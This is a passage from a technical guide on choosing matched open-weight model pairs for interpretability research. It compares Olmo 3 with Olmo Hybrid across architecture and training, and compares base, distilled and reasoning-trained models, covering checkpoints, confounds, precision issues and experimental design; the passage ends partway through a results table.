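| Layers that mix tokens | 24 sliding-window, 8 full attention | 24 Gated DeltaNet, 8 full attention | This is the factor under study |
| Normalization | After each step | Before each step in Gated DeltaNet layers, after it in attention layers | Size of activations by layer, lens readouts |
| Width and heads | 4,096; 32 heads | 3,840; 30 heads | Effective rank, SAE features, counts of heads |
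| Parameters | 6.8B | 7.0B | Few |
| Pretraining tokens | 5.9T | 5.5T | How much the model knows |
| Pretraining mix | The 7B mix | The improved mix from Olmo 3 32B | Probes for facts and topics |
| Learning rate | Piecewise schedule | Cosine decay to 10% of the maximum | Comparisons of late checkpoints |
| Midtraining | One run on 100B tokens | Two runs on 100B tokens each, merged; doubled batch size; lightly filtered data | Features for mathematics, code and reasoning |
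| Long-context extension | 50B tokens | 100B tokens | Retrieval heads, anything on long prompts |
| Position method after extension | YaRN | DroPE | How attention depends on distance |

The widths differ because a Gated DeltaNet layer has more parameters than an attention layer of the same width. A hybrid with Olmo 3's width and 32 heads came to 7.7 billion parameters, so the developers removed two heads to match Olmo 3's parameter count instead of its width. This reduced the total to 7.0 billion and the width to 3,840.

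A vector from Olmo 3 therefore has the wrong length for Olmo Hybrid, which rules out the direct swap that Ward and colleagues made between Llama and its reasoning version. Even if the widths were equal, the swap would make little sense between models with unrelated starting weights. An SAE dictionary of 32,768 features is 8 times the width of Olmo 3 but about 8.5 times the width of Olmo Hybrid, so a researcher has to decide whether to match the number of features or the ratio of features to width.

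The appendix's list of changes omits normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size. According to Hugging Face's documentation, OLMo 2, whose design Olmo 3 largely follows, normalizes the output of each attention and feed-forward step. The Olmo 3 code in MaxText, another open-source model library, does the same. But in Hugging Face's code for Olmo Hybrid, the 24 Gated DeltaNet layers normalize the input to each step instead. However, *Olmo Hybrid* describes its small Olmo 3-style transformers as normalizing inputs too, so the released training code is worth checking.

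If Hugging Face's code reflects how Ai2 trained the model, this difference could matter a lot for interpretability. Normalizing a step's output limits how much that step can add to the residual stream, whereas normalizing only its input doesn't. If a researcher found that activations grow faster with depth in Olmo Hybrid, or that the answer can be decoded with a lens at an earlier layer, she could easily mistake an effect of normalization for an effect of recurrence.

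She can search both published pretraining mixes for the facts she is studying. Ai2 also made some early runs of the hybrid on the 7B mix and saw similar benchmark trends, which suggests that the choice of mix has little effect on average performance, though it could still affect any single fact. The difference in learning rates matters less in the first part of pretraining, when the two schedules are nearly the same.

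The best evidence that the pretraining differences are minor comes from smaller models. Using models of up to about 1 billion parameters, which all had the same data and optimizer settings, the developers fitted a formula for each architecture:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss (the error in predicting text), *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants, and α and β are unrelated to those in the Gated DeltaNet update. The formulas predicted a loss of about 2.16 for Olmo 3 7B and 2.14 for Olmo Hybrid 7B. The actual losses were 2.17 and 2.14. So the architecture alone would produce a gap of about 0.02, and the real gap is about 0.03. The remaining 0.01 could come from the data mix, the learning rate or prediction errors, which are nearly that large. This supports the view in Ai2's announcement that the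 gains come from the architecture. The other differences could still affect the activations, because models with the same loss can differ internally.

### Choosing the training stage

The list of differences gets longer with each stage of training, and the later ones are harder to dismiss. At the end of pretraining, Olmo Hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on code (17.1 against 19.6). After midtraining, it scored slightly higher (32.9 against 32.1). Perhaps the hybrid learns more from concentrated code data, but the reversal could also come from the larger batches, the filtering or the merging, which averages the weights of two separately trained models. For studying how the two architectures represent code, the checkpoints from the end of pretraining are a better comparison.

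Long-context extension adds another difference. YaRN, the method used for Olmo 3, slows the slowest-turning parts of the rotary position signal so that they cover a longer text. DroPE removes the signal altogether, leaving the attention layers to get their sense of order from the recurrent layers and from the fact that tokens can't see ahead. The developers tried both methods on the hybrid and tested the results on RULER, a benchmark for long texts:

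| Model | Position method | RULER at 4,000 tokens | RULER at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | YaRN | 95.8 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | YaRN | 92.8 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | DroPE | 92.2 | 85.0 |

At 64,000 tokens, the released hybrid, which uses DroPE, leads Olmo 3 by 14.1 points. DroPE accounts for 8.1 of those points, and the other 6.0 come from some combination of the architecture, the extra long-context training and the changes to midtraining. If a researcher found that the hybrid's retrieval heads depend less on distance than Olmo 3's, the obvious explanation would be that DroPE removed the position signal from those heads. She could avoid this confound by comparing the midtrained checkpoints, in which both models still have that signal.

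The best stage to compare is usually the earliest one at which both models show the behavior being studied. For backtracking, that may be after midtraining, because the midtraining mix includes thinking traces. The post-trained versions are even less closely matched, partly because Ai2 added tool-use examples to the hybrid's reasoning data.

### Running both models the same way

Two models run in the same number format can still differ in how accurate their activations are. Software often compiles a model to make it run faster, combining operations in a way that slightly changes the order in which numbers are added. The resulting error is about one part in ten million per operation, according to comments in the code of vLLM, a program for running language models. This error does little harm in attention layers, but in Gated DeltaNet layers it enters the state and compounds with every token.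 In one comparison, the compiled and uncompiled versions of Olmo Hybrid agreed on the most likely next token only about 15% of the time. Agreement rose to about 83% when vLLM's developers left the Gated DeltaNet layers uncompiled.

Olmo Hybrid's developers had the same problem when they tested its post-trained versions. Scores fell sharply unless they turned off compilation or stored the state in 32-bit precision. Before comparing activations, a researcher should therefore run the hybrid uncompiled and check that the results don't change when the state is stored in 32-bit precision.

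Olmo 3 may have a software problem of its own. Its developers applied YaRN only to the full-attention layers, but according to a comment in MaxText's code, Hugging Face's library also applies it to the sliding-window layers. This may not be true of every version of the library, but where it is, 24 sliding-window layers receive position signals that differ from those in training.

### Matching on tokens or on ability

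Olmo Hybrid learns more from each token than Olmo 3, reaching the same score on the knowledge test MMLU with 49% fewer pretraining tokens. A researcher can therefore match the two models on training tokens or on ability, but not on both.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to recover a country's capital from the activations at the country's name, and the probe is right 80% of the time in Olmo Hybrid and 70% in Olmo 3. Recurrent layers might make facts easier to recover from activations, or the hybrid may have learned more capitals, as a better transformer would have.

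Intermediate checkpoints can help distinguish these explanations. To match the models on tokens, a researcher can compare checkpoints trained on the same number of tokens, ideally from the first part of training, when the learning rates are still the same. To match them on ability, she can compare Olmo 3 at the end of pretraining, after 5.9 trillion tokens, with Olmo Hybrid after about 3.0 trillion, where their MMLU scores are equal.

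She should also compare the hybrid's 3.0-trillion-token checkpoint with its final pretraining checkpoint to see how much the probe improves as one architecture gains knowledge. If the probe's accuracy in the hybrid rises from 71% to 80% between them, greater knowledge can explain almost the whole gap between the hybrid and Olmo 3. If accuracy is already 79% at 3.0 trillion tokens, architecture is a much better explanation.

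Matching on ability has two weaknesses. First, the hybrid's checkpoint is about halfway through a cosine schedule, so its learning rate is still about half its maximum, whereas Olmo 3's has finished falling. Taking both checkpoints from the middle of their runs reduces this difference. Second, the hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens to reach Olmo 3's loss on web text, and between 19% and 58% fewer to match it on six other benchmarks, so the matching checkpoint could be anywhere from about 2.5 trillion to 4.8 trillion tokens, depending on the test. MMLU is especially risky because scores on it depend partly on practice with multiple-choice questions, and the two pretraining mixes differ. In the example, the best measure would be how many capitals each model can name when asked.

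### Parts without a counterpart

Both Olmo models have a residual stream, feed-forward steps and eight full-attention layers, so a researcher can use the same probes, lenses and SAEs on these parts. The other 24 layers are harder to compare because many transformer studies rely on attention patterns, which show how much weight a head gives each earlier token, and Gated DeltaNet heads don't compute them.

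It is possible to calculate something similar. Applying the update repeatedly from an empty state gives the head's output as a weighted sum of all the values so far:

*y*ₜ = Σᵢ *w*ₜᵢ *v*ᵢ, where *w*ₜᵢ = *k*ᵢᵀ *A*ᵢ₊₁ *A*ᵢ₊₂ … *A*ₜ *q*ₜ and *A*ⱼ = αⱼ(*I* − 2βⱼ *k*ⱼ*k*ⱼᵀ)

The number *w*ₜᵢ acts like an attention weight from token *t* to token *i*. (In the code's version of the update, each weight also includes a factor of the doubled β at token *i*.) Unlike attention weights, these can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. They also depend on every token between *i* and *t*, since each of those tokens may have faded or overwritten what the head stored at *i*. In an attention head, an intervening token can reduce the weight on an earlier token, but it reduces the weights on all earlier tokens by the same proportion. A heat map of these weights may therefore look like an attention pattern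 but not support the same conclusions.

The state has no close equivalent in Olmo 3. It holds about 553,000 numbers per layer, regardless of the text's length. A sliding-window layer in Olmo 3 7B keeps the keys and values of up to 4,096 tokens, or about 34 million numbers, which is 60 times as many. *Olmo Hybrid* gives a ratio of 15 for a more compact kind of attention, which Olmo 3 7B doesn't use. A transformer stores each token's keys and values separately, so a researcher can delete those of one token and see what changes. The hybrid's state adds the contributions of all the tokens together.

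Gated DeltaNet layers also contain short convolutions, which blend each token's query, key and value with those of the three tokens before it. This gives every such layer direct access to the preceding token. In a transformer, particular attention heads usually provide this access, so a search for "previous-token heads" could find few or none in the hybrid even though the model can still use information from the preceding token.

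### Stricter pairs at smaller sizes

The small models behind the loss formulas are a stricter match than the 7B pair. *Olmo Hybrid* covers seven nominal sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with the same data, optimizer settings and batch sizes for every architecture. Here the developers chose to match width, depth and number of heads, so the parameter counts differ. Further models vary one design choice at a time:

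| Architecture at 1B | Share of attention layers | Bits per byte (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 50% | 0.674 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid (the design used at 7B) | 25% | 0.669 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 12.5% | 0.675 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 0% | 0.677 |
| Mamba2 hybrid | 25% | 0.698 |
| Mamba2 only | 0% | 0.718 |

This set would be ideal for interpretability. A researcher could follow one type of attention head as the share of attention layers falls from 100% to 12.5% and see whether the remaining heads take over its function. Comparing the last two rows would show whether a finding depends on the kind of recurrence. But the paper announces no weights for these models. The data and training code are public, so others could retrain the smaller ones. At the largest token budget, a 60-million-parameter model needs about 10 billion tokens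 and a 1-billion-parameter model about 160 billion. Ai2's Olmicro models are available and similar in size, but they are all hybrids and have no matching transformers.

Pythia and Mamba are the best-known pair with public weights. Researchers trained both families on the Pile for about 300 billion tokens, with the same tokenizer, and both include models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They are less alike than the Olmo pair in one respect: Mamba has no separate feed-forward steps and compensates with twice as many layers, so there is no natural way to pair up layers or feed-forward neurons.

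*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, from these two families, to test whether different architectures learn the same features. It trained SAEs on both models, ran them over the same text, and matched each feature in one model to the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most closely. Most features had a similar counterpart. Since the training data was the same, this is decent evidence that the data shapes many features more than the architecture does, though differences between the two SAEs could also lower the similarity scores.

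The study also examined induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. When a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", an induction circuit predicts "Potter". In a transformer, one attention head marks "Potter" as the token that came after "Harry", and a later head uses that mark to find "Potter". *Towards Universality* found a similarly structured circuit in Mamba, except that Mamba writes information about a token into its state at the next position, which the paper calls the off-by-one motif. Mamba has short convolutions like those in Gated DeltaNet, so Olmo Hybrid would be a good place to look for the same motif.

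The similarity between Pythia and Mamba may not extend to the Olmo pair. Mamba's update can shrink each part of its state but can't swap two parts, and *Olmo Hybrid* cites proofs that this leaves Mamba with much the same limits as a transformer on problems like the shell game. Gated DeltaNet, which Olmo Hybrid uses, doesn't share those limits, so Olmo Hybrid could differ more from Olmo 3 than Mamba does from Pythia. A crosscoder trained on the Olmo models could test this.

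### What unmatched hybrids can show

Later studies have covered newer and more varied architectures, usually with less closely matched models. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) studied how models learn a task from examples in the prompt, comparing three transformers (Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5), two recurrent models (Mamba and Mamba2) and two hybrids (Zamba2 and Hymba). Zamba2 alternates attention layers with groups of Mamba2 layers, while Hymba runs attention and Mamba side by side in every layer. All seven models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, but they come from different developers, who used different training data and numbers of tokens.

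The study looked for function vectors, which are head outputs that represent a task, such as naming a country's capital. For each head, the researchers averaged its output at the last token over prompts with correct examples. They then scrambled the examples, replaced the head's output with this average, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The heads with the largest effects are the function-vector heads. The researchers also tested these heads by adding their average outputs to prompts without examples.

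On tasks that require stored knowledge, adding the outputs of attention heads improved both hybrids a lot, while adding those of Mamba heads barely helped. The researchers conclude that hybrids rely mainly on attention for these tasks, however their layers are combined. This conclusion holds even though the models are unmatched, because both kinds of layer in a hybrid were trained on the same text.

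Of the two hybrids, Zamba2 provides the stronger evidence. The researchers treated the whole Mamba part of each Hymba layer as a single head, so 800 of Hymba's 832 heads are attention heads, and even a random selection would consist almost entirely of them. In Zamba2, only 192 of 2,560 heads are attention heads, so their dominant role is much more surprising.

Comparisons between the models need more caution. Wang and colleagues found that function vectors had little effect on Mamba2 and suggest that it learns from examples in a different way. Comparing it with the original Mamba is fairly informative because the same research group trained both on the Pile. Llama and Qwen learned from trillions of tokens of other text, so comparing Mamba2 with them is not informative. Adding Pythia-1.4B would have given the study a transformer trained on the same data as the recurrent models.

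Matching size and token budget isn't enough to isolate architecture either. Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent model, and Olmo 3 7B both have 7 billion parameters and about 6 trillion training tokens. In Ai2's tests, Falcon Mamba solved 0.1% of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 49.0% for Olmo 3. Recurrence is unlikely to explain the gap, because Falcon Mamba scored 37.5% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. Its training data or a problem with the test format seems more plausible.

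The Olmo pair would allow a better version of the function-vector experiment. In both models, the eight full-attention layers contain a quarter of the heads that mix tokens. On short prompts, every attention head in Olmo 3 can attend to the whole text, so limited range would not confine function-vector heads to those eight layers. If these heads cluster there in Olmo Hybrid but are spread across all 32 layers in Olmo 3, the Gated DeltaNet layers are probably the reason. If they cluster there in both models, the cause is more likely to be something the models share, such as the depth of those layers.

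## Which open pairs differ mainly in reasoning training?

Pairs that differ in reasoning training are far more common than pairs that differ in architecture, but they are easier to mismatch. Many models that seem to be the "non-reasoning" half of a pair have had some reasoning training, and the other half's training usually teaches more than reasoning, including a chat format and another model's writing style.

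### Olmo 3's branches

Both problems affect Olmo 3, but researchers can work around them using its published checkpoints and data. The Think branch starts from the base model. For its SFT stage, Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7B model on about 2.3 million examples, mostly mathematics, code and precise instructions. The reasoning traces came largely from other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The released SFT checkpoint is a weighted average of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates.

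The DPO stage pairs an answer from Qwen3 32B with a worse one from Qwen3 0.6B, both with thinking switched on. Both answers contain a long reasoning trace, so the model learns to prefer good reasoning to bad. A 7B development checkpoint averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks. When the developers fine-tuned it further on the better answers alone, the average fell to 64.5. When they used DPO on the pairs instead, it rose to 72.9.

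In the RLVR stage, the model writes a group of *G* answers to each prompt, and a scorer gives each answer a reward *r*ᵢ. The advantage of answer *i* is its reward minus the group's average:

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*_G)/*G*

Training makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, none is above or below average, so the developers drop the group. The method is a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is used in some form to train most open reasoning models. About 29% of the 105,000 prompts are mathematics, 29% are instructions that a program can check, 22% are code and 20% are general chat, which is scored by a language model.

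The RL-Zero branch, which skips SFT and DPO, has separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and a general mix.

The Instruct branch is the one that misleads people. It answers without a thinking trace, so it looks like the natural control for Think, but it starts from the Think SFT checkpoint instead of the base model. The developers did this because it worked better: putting thinking SFT first raised the Instruct model's average score from 44.5 to 47.8. They then trained it on short answers and function calls, followed by its own DPO and reinforcement learning. The 7B scores show what happened along the way:

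| 7B checkpoint | Trained from | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think SFT | Base | 57.6 | 77.9 |
| Think DPO | Think SFT | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| Think, final | Think DPO | 64.6 | 88.2 |
| Instruct SFT | Think SFT | 7.2 | 81.7 |
| Instruct DPO | Instruct SFT | 20.4 | 82.0 |
| Instruct, final | Instruct DPO | 32.5 | 85.6 |

Think and Instruct therefore both had reasoning training, and Instruct later learned to answer briefly. If a researcher finds a backtracking direction in both models, reasoning training may still have created it, because both could have inherited it from Think SFT. If she finds it only in Think, the training on short answers may have removed it from Instruct.

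The two branches can instead be used to study what happens inside a reasoning model when it learns to stop reasoning aloud. The closest pair for this is Think SFT and Instruct SFT. Mathematics scores drop sharply from Think SFT to Instruct SFT, and it would be interesting to know how much of the model's internal mechanism for reasoning remains.

### Reasoning data in the base model

Olmo 3 Base was also trained on reasoning data, because its midtraining mix includes thinking traces. The developers made one set with GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to teach seven skills, including backtracking and self-evaluation. In a trial on an intermediate version of the mix, adding thinking traces and instruction data raised the average base score from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7, with the number of tokens held constant. The long-context stage then takes about two thirds of its tokens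 from the midtraining mix, so the model probably trains on more of these traces in that stage.

A backtracking direction found in Olmo 3 Base may come from midtraining. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining is a better "before" model because the developers had not yet deliberately added any reasoning traces. Its web text may still include some chatbot output, but researchers can search the training data for it.

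The checkpoints before and after midtraining differ in more than reasoning traces, because the midtraining mix also contains a lot of new mathematics and code. The developers' trial with and without traces comes much closer to isolating their effect, although the run without traces also left out the instruction data. A group with enough computing power could repeat the trial from the public data and leave out only the traces.

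### A pair for each question

| Question | Olmo 3 pair | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| What does imitating long reasoning add? | Base and Think SFT | Chat template, instruction following, habits of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 |
| What does preferring better reasoning add? | Think SFT and Think DPO | Exposure to Qwen3's style |
| What does RLVR add after SFT and DPO? | Think DPO and final Think | Rewards for instruction following and chat |
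| What does more RLVR add? | Olmo 3 Think 32B and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Almost nothing known |
| What does RLVR add by itself? | 7B Base and RL-Zero Math | Answer format; the base has already read thinking traces |

The final Think model is a poor choice for studying SFT, because a change between it and the base could come from any of the three training stages. Taking the same measurement at all four checkpoints is better, because it shows at which stage the result changes.

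Comparisons across the RLVR stage need care because much of what it teaches isn't reasoning in the usual sense. Between the DPO checkpoint and the final 7B model, IFEval rose by 12 points and AIME 2025 by only 2, while AIME 2024 fell by 3. A feature that appears at this stage may reflect obeying formatting rules more than solving problems. RL-Zero Math avoids this by using only mathematics prompts. Its developers also removed prompts that overlapped with the pretraining and midtraining data, so that the model couldn't improve by recalling answers, and ran a control with random rewards.

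The closest match in the table is Olmo 3 Think 32B and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. They come from the same reinforcement learning run on the same prompts, the first after 750 steps and the second after 2,300. The later model scores higher on AIME 2025 (78.1, up from 72.5) and on IFBench, a harder test of following instructions (68.1, up from 47.6). Comparing them can't show what reinforcement learning does at the start, but it is an excellent way to test whether an internal change grows as reinforcement learning continues.

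### DeepSeek's distilled models

Most published comparisons use DeepSeek's distilled models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning other developers' models on R1's output. The usual mistake is to pair one with the wrong parent. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, use these pairs:

| Distilled model | Parent |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
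| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |

DeepSeek's model card lists two more pairs. The 7B version comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another mathematics model, and the 70B version comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained.

In Venhoff and colleagues' tests, the 1.5B model solved 93.4% of the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its true parent solved 66.5%, and the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 39.1%. A researcher who used the ordinary model as the parent would attribute a 54-point gain to distillation, though about half of it came from Alibaba's mathematics training.

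With the right parent, these pairs are good for questions about imitation but not about reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek trained the students only by SFT. To study reinforcement learning, a researcher can use Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), a set of models trained with it directly from Qwen2.5 base models. Qwen2.5-32B is especially useful because three reasoning models start from its pretrained weights: R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained by SFT; ORZ-32B, trained by reinforcement learning; and QwQ-32B, trained by SFT and then reinforcement learning. However, their later training differs in data as well as in method.

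### Unknown pressure on the chain of thought

Developers of open-weight models often shape the chain of thought, and they don't always explain how in their reports. DeepSeek is fairly open about R1. It began with SFT on readable traces, and during reinforcement learning it rewarded the model for reasoning in one language. It later filtered out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. In the last stage, a reward model for harmlessness scored the chain of thought as well as the answer. MiniMax trained the reasoning of its M1 model heavily against a reward model that turned out to favor longer outputs, and the developers had to keep correcting it. Alibaba doesn't specify in its Qwen3 report whether preference training covered the chain of thought or only the answer.

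This can distort an interpretability result. Suppose a probe detects doubt in a reasoning model's activations where the text sounds confident. Reasoning training may separate what a model computes from what it writes. Alternatively, the reward model may have given low scores to expressions of doubt, so this developer's training removed the words and left the internal state in place. A distilled student may learn the same pattern from its teacher's text without being trained with the reward model.

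The list of differences should therefore have a row for everything that filtered or scored the chain of thought. Olmo 3's developers also shaped their traces by removing SFT examples with unfinished or very repetitive reasoning, many Chinese characters, or Chinese political values in the reasoning. But they published the filtering scripts and the reinforcement learning code, so a researcher can check which part of each response the scorers evaluated.

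### One model with thinking switched on or off

Qwen3, SmolLM3 and Apertus 1.5 can answer with or without a chain of thought, but switching it off doesn't undo the training that taught them to write one. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own comparison, noting that Claude with thinking switched off differs from Claude's base model, which nobody outside Anthropic can use. Alibaba first taught Qwen3 to reason at length and only later used SFT to add a non-thinking mode that answers directly.

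*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) used circuit analysis, a search for the components that a behavior depends on, and found no attention heads reserved for thinking in models whose thinking can be turned on or off. Turning thinking off activated a broader and less efficient set of heads. A researcher who treats the non-thinking mode as a model without reasoning training will mistake these compensating heads for part of an ordinary model's circuit.

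Switching thinking on and off within one model is the right way to test a claim about what thinking does when a model answers. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) first concluded that reasoning training made models worse at responding with warmth and restraint, because three reasoning models (o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1) scored about two points lower on emotional support than different chat models. The study then made 11 comparisons with thinking switched on and off within single models and found no effect. It withdrew the claim, since the original gap could have come from any difference between the models.

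Even with identical weights, removing the chain of thought changes both the content of the reasoning and the expected format. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of when a model decides to intervene, separated these effects by replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. With no reasoning, the base model intervened almost every time. The filler changed more decisions than removal did, so disrupting the format was enough to alter the model's behavior. Restoring the first half of the original reasoning moved the decisions back toward the original ones, so the content also mattered, but an on-off comparison alone would have overstated its effect. Comparisons of activations with thinking on and off should include a filler condition for the same reason.

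### Models trained for controlled comparisons

In *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) trained some student models on reasoning traces and others on short answers from the same teacher, a control that DeepSeek's distilled models lack. The teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answered each prompt once with reasoning on and once with it off. The researchers collected 1.6 million pairs of answers, 1.3 million on general topics and 300,000 on mathematics, and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5 base models at five sizes from 0.5B to 14B, without reinforcement learning.

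These are probably the best public models for studying what long reasoning traces add to ordinary instruction tuning. Both students share a parent model, prompts and a teacher, so the teacher's style and any quirks should affect both. With general training data, a 3B reasoning student matched or came close to a 14B short-answer student on open-ended questions and mathematics. The benefit was less consistent on general multiple-choice questions.

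The students still differ in how much text they learned from. Reasoning traces are 5 to 20 times longer than the short answers, according to a follow-up summarized on Hugging Face's *Scale or Reason* page, so training on the same prompts gives the reasoning student far more tokens. Whether a comparison matches prompts or training compute affects the conclusion. When the follow-up matched compute, short answers were at or near the best trade-off in most configurations, and reasoning was too only on open-ended tasks at 7B and above. For an interpretability study, the reasoning student's weights may have moved further from the base simply because it trained on more text. The teacher probably also got more problems right with reasoning on, so the long-answer data may contain fewer mistakes.

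Both the short-answer and the reasoning students are on Hugging Face. The released datasets total about 3.4 million rows, which doesn't obviously correspond to 1.6 million pairs, so anyone tracing a feature to its training examples should first find out which rows each student saw.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, controlled the answers more tightly. They had Qwen3-32B solve 20,480 mathematics problems with thinking on and kept only correct solutions. One copy of the dataset contained the thinking and the written-up solution, and the other contained only the solution. The final text was therefore identical, and equally correct, in both. They also made a dataset of long reasoning about Countdown, a simple arithmetic game. The results for Qwen3-14B-Base were:

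| Training data | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (science) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 44.1% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Solutions only | 17.0% | 48.3% | 69.1% | 71.7% |
| Thinking and solutions | 66.0% | 63.3% | 74.4% | 68.9% |
| Countdown with thinking | 41.7% | 53.0% | 65.4% | 61.3% |

The reasoning model scores 12.6 points higher than the base model on MMLU-Pro, but training on solutions alone, without any thinking text, produced 7.3 of those points. Comparing only the base and reasoning models would therefore overstate the effect of reasoning. On AIME, by contrast, the solutions alone added only 2.3 of the 51.3 points. Internal differences between a base and a reasoning model are likely to be a similar mixture, and researchers can use the solutions-only model to subtract the part that comes from learning to answer questions at all. The Countdown model was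 trained in long reasoning but not on the competition-style problems, so features that it shares with the mathematics model are good candidates for general reasoning procedures.

Ren and colleagues also found that it matters when training stops. Early in SFT, responses became very long, models often repeatedly pursued unproductive lines of reasoning, and performance on several tests fell below the base model's. With further training, the responses shortened and performance recovered. A researcher who compares the base model with an early checkpoint may therefore end up studying this unproductive reasoning.

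Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained over 100 small models for *EvoLM* to study how the stages of training interact. Most have 1 or 4 billion parameters. The models share the LLaMA-2 architecture and go through pretraining on educational web text, continued pretraining on mathematics, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The team released the data for every stage. Each model finished its own learning-rate schedule, which avoids a common problem with intermediate checkpoints, whose schedules are incomplete.

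Researchers can use the suite to hold one training stage constant while varying another. For example, they can apply the same SFT and reinforcement learning to 1B models previously trained on between 0 and 42 billion tokens of mathematics. Qi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped more when the model had been trained on more mathematics, and could leave the model worse than SFT alone when it had been trained on none. If a reasoning feature follows the same pattern, reinforcement learning may depend on something the earlier stage produced.

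EvoLM is less suitable for studying backtracking. Its SFT data consists of question-and-answer pairs based on two standard mathematics datasets, so the models get little training in long, self-correcting reasoning. The models are also weak. A typical 1B model solved 12.8% of the mathematics problems after SFT and 17.5% after reinforcement learning.

### Which text should the models read?

After choosing a pair, a researcher has to decide what text to run through it. If each model reads its own output, she studies both models as people use them, but she also compares two different texts. A reasoning model writes "Wait" much more often than a base model, so the average activations would differ even if the two networks were identical.

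Giving both models the same text removes that problem, but the source of the text matters. A base model would almost never produce a reasoning trace, and a reasoning model would similarly be unlikely to produce the base model's attempt. Differences between the models may therefore partly reflect how unlikely the text is under each one. Human-written solutions are a useful third option, though they may also be more likely under one model than the other.

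The most informative design is for each model to read its own output and the other's. Let *M*(*R*, *r*) be some measurement, such as the average strength of a direction linked to doubt, when the reasoning model *R* reads text *r* that it wrote. *B* and *b* stand for the base model and its text. The difference between the models on their own outputs splits into two parts:

*M*(*R*, *r*) − *M*(*B*, *b*) = [*M*(*R*, *r*) − *M*(*B*, *r*)] + [*M*(*B*, *r*) − *M*(*B*, *b*)]

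The first bracket changes the model and keeps the text, while the second changes the text and keeps the model. Suppose the measurements are as follows:

| | Reading the reasoning model's text | Reading the base model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 8 | 3 |
| Base model | 6 | 2 |

The models differ by 6 points when each is run on its own outputs, with 4 points due to the text and 2 due to the model. When both are run on the base model's text, they differ by 1 point. The effect of the model therefore depends on the text, and a study using only one text would miss this.

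Differences in output length complicate any comparison that uses the models' own outputs. During reinforcement learning, Olmo 3's reasoning answers averaged 14,628 tokens. An average over all positions would therefore come mostly from text beyond the 4,096-token window of its sliding-window layers, whereas a short answer fits inside the window. Comparing only the first few hundred tokens avoids this, but one model may have finished its solution while the other is still restating the problem. It helps to compare the models both at equal positions and at equivalent steps, such as the first statement of a result.

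Chat templates are a particular problem for base models. Olmo 3's developers kept special chat markers out of midtraining because, in trials, base models trained on them kept producing them during tests, and scores on one mathematics test fell from 49 to 0. A chat prompt would therefore contain markers that the released base model was never trained on. Plain text for both models is therefore the better choice for the main comparison, and running the reasoning model again with its template would show how much difference the template makes.

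### What reasoning training changes inside a model

Ward and colleagues found the backtracking direction in Llama-3.1-8B while it processed traces written by the reasoning model, so it is unclear what the direction represents in the base model. Because base models are good at predicting what a writer will do next, the direction may represent that the writer of the trace is about to change course, rather than doubt about the model's own solution. Deriving the direction from the base model's own attempts at problems, or from human solutions that contain corrections, would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

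Some of their other results suggest that the direction represents something broader than backtracking. At layer 10, where it works best, it doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait". It is active during much ordinary reasoning, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Adding random noise to the activations also produced more "Wait"s, though fewer than adding the direction did. Ward and colleagues conclude that they have found one component of the mechanism and suspect that several such signals combine.

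Venhoff and colleagues asked a larger question: how much of a reasoning model's advantage can be rebuilt from its base model? They worked with nine pairs and proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's sentences to sort them into a few kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. The dictionaries they used had 5 to 15 categories.
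2. They ran the reasoning model's text through the base model and marked the positions where the two predicted different next tokens.
3. For each category, they trained a vector that pushed the base model toward the reasoning model's choice at those positions.
4. They let the base model write its own solutions. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the sparse autoencoder picked a category from the reasoning model's activations, and the matching vector steered the base model.

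If steering closes most of the gap in accuracy, the base model could already carry out the steps and mainly lacked a sense of when to use them. These are some of the results on MATH500:

| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
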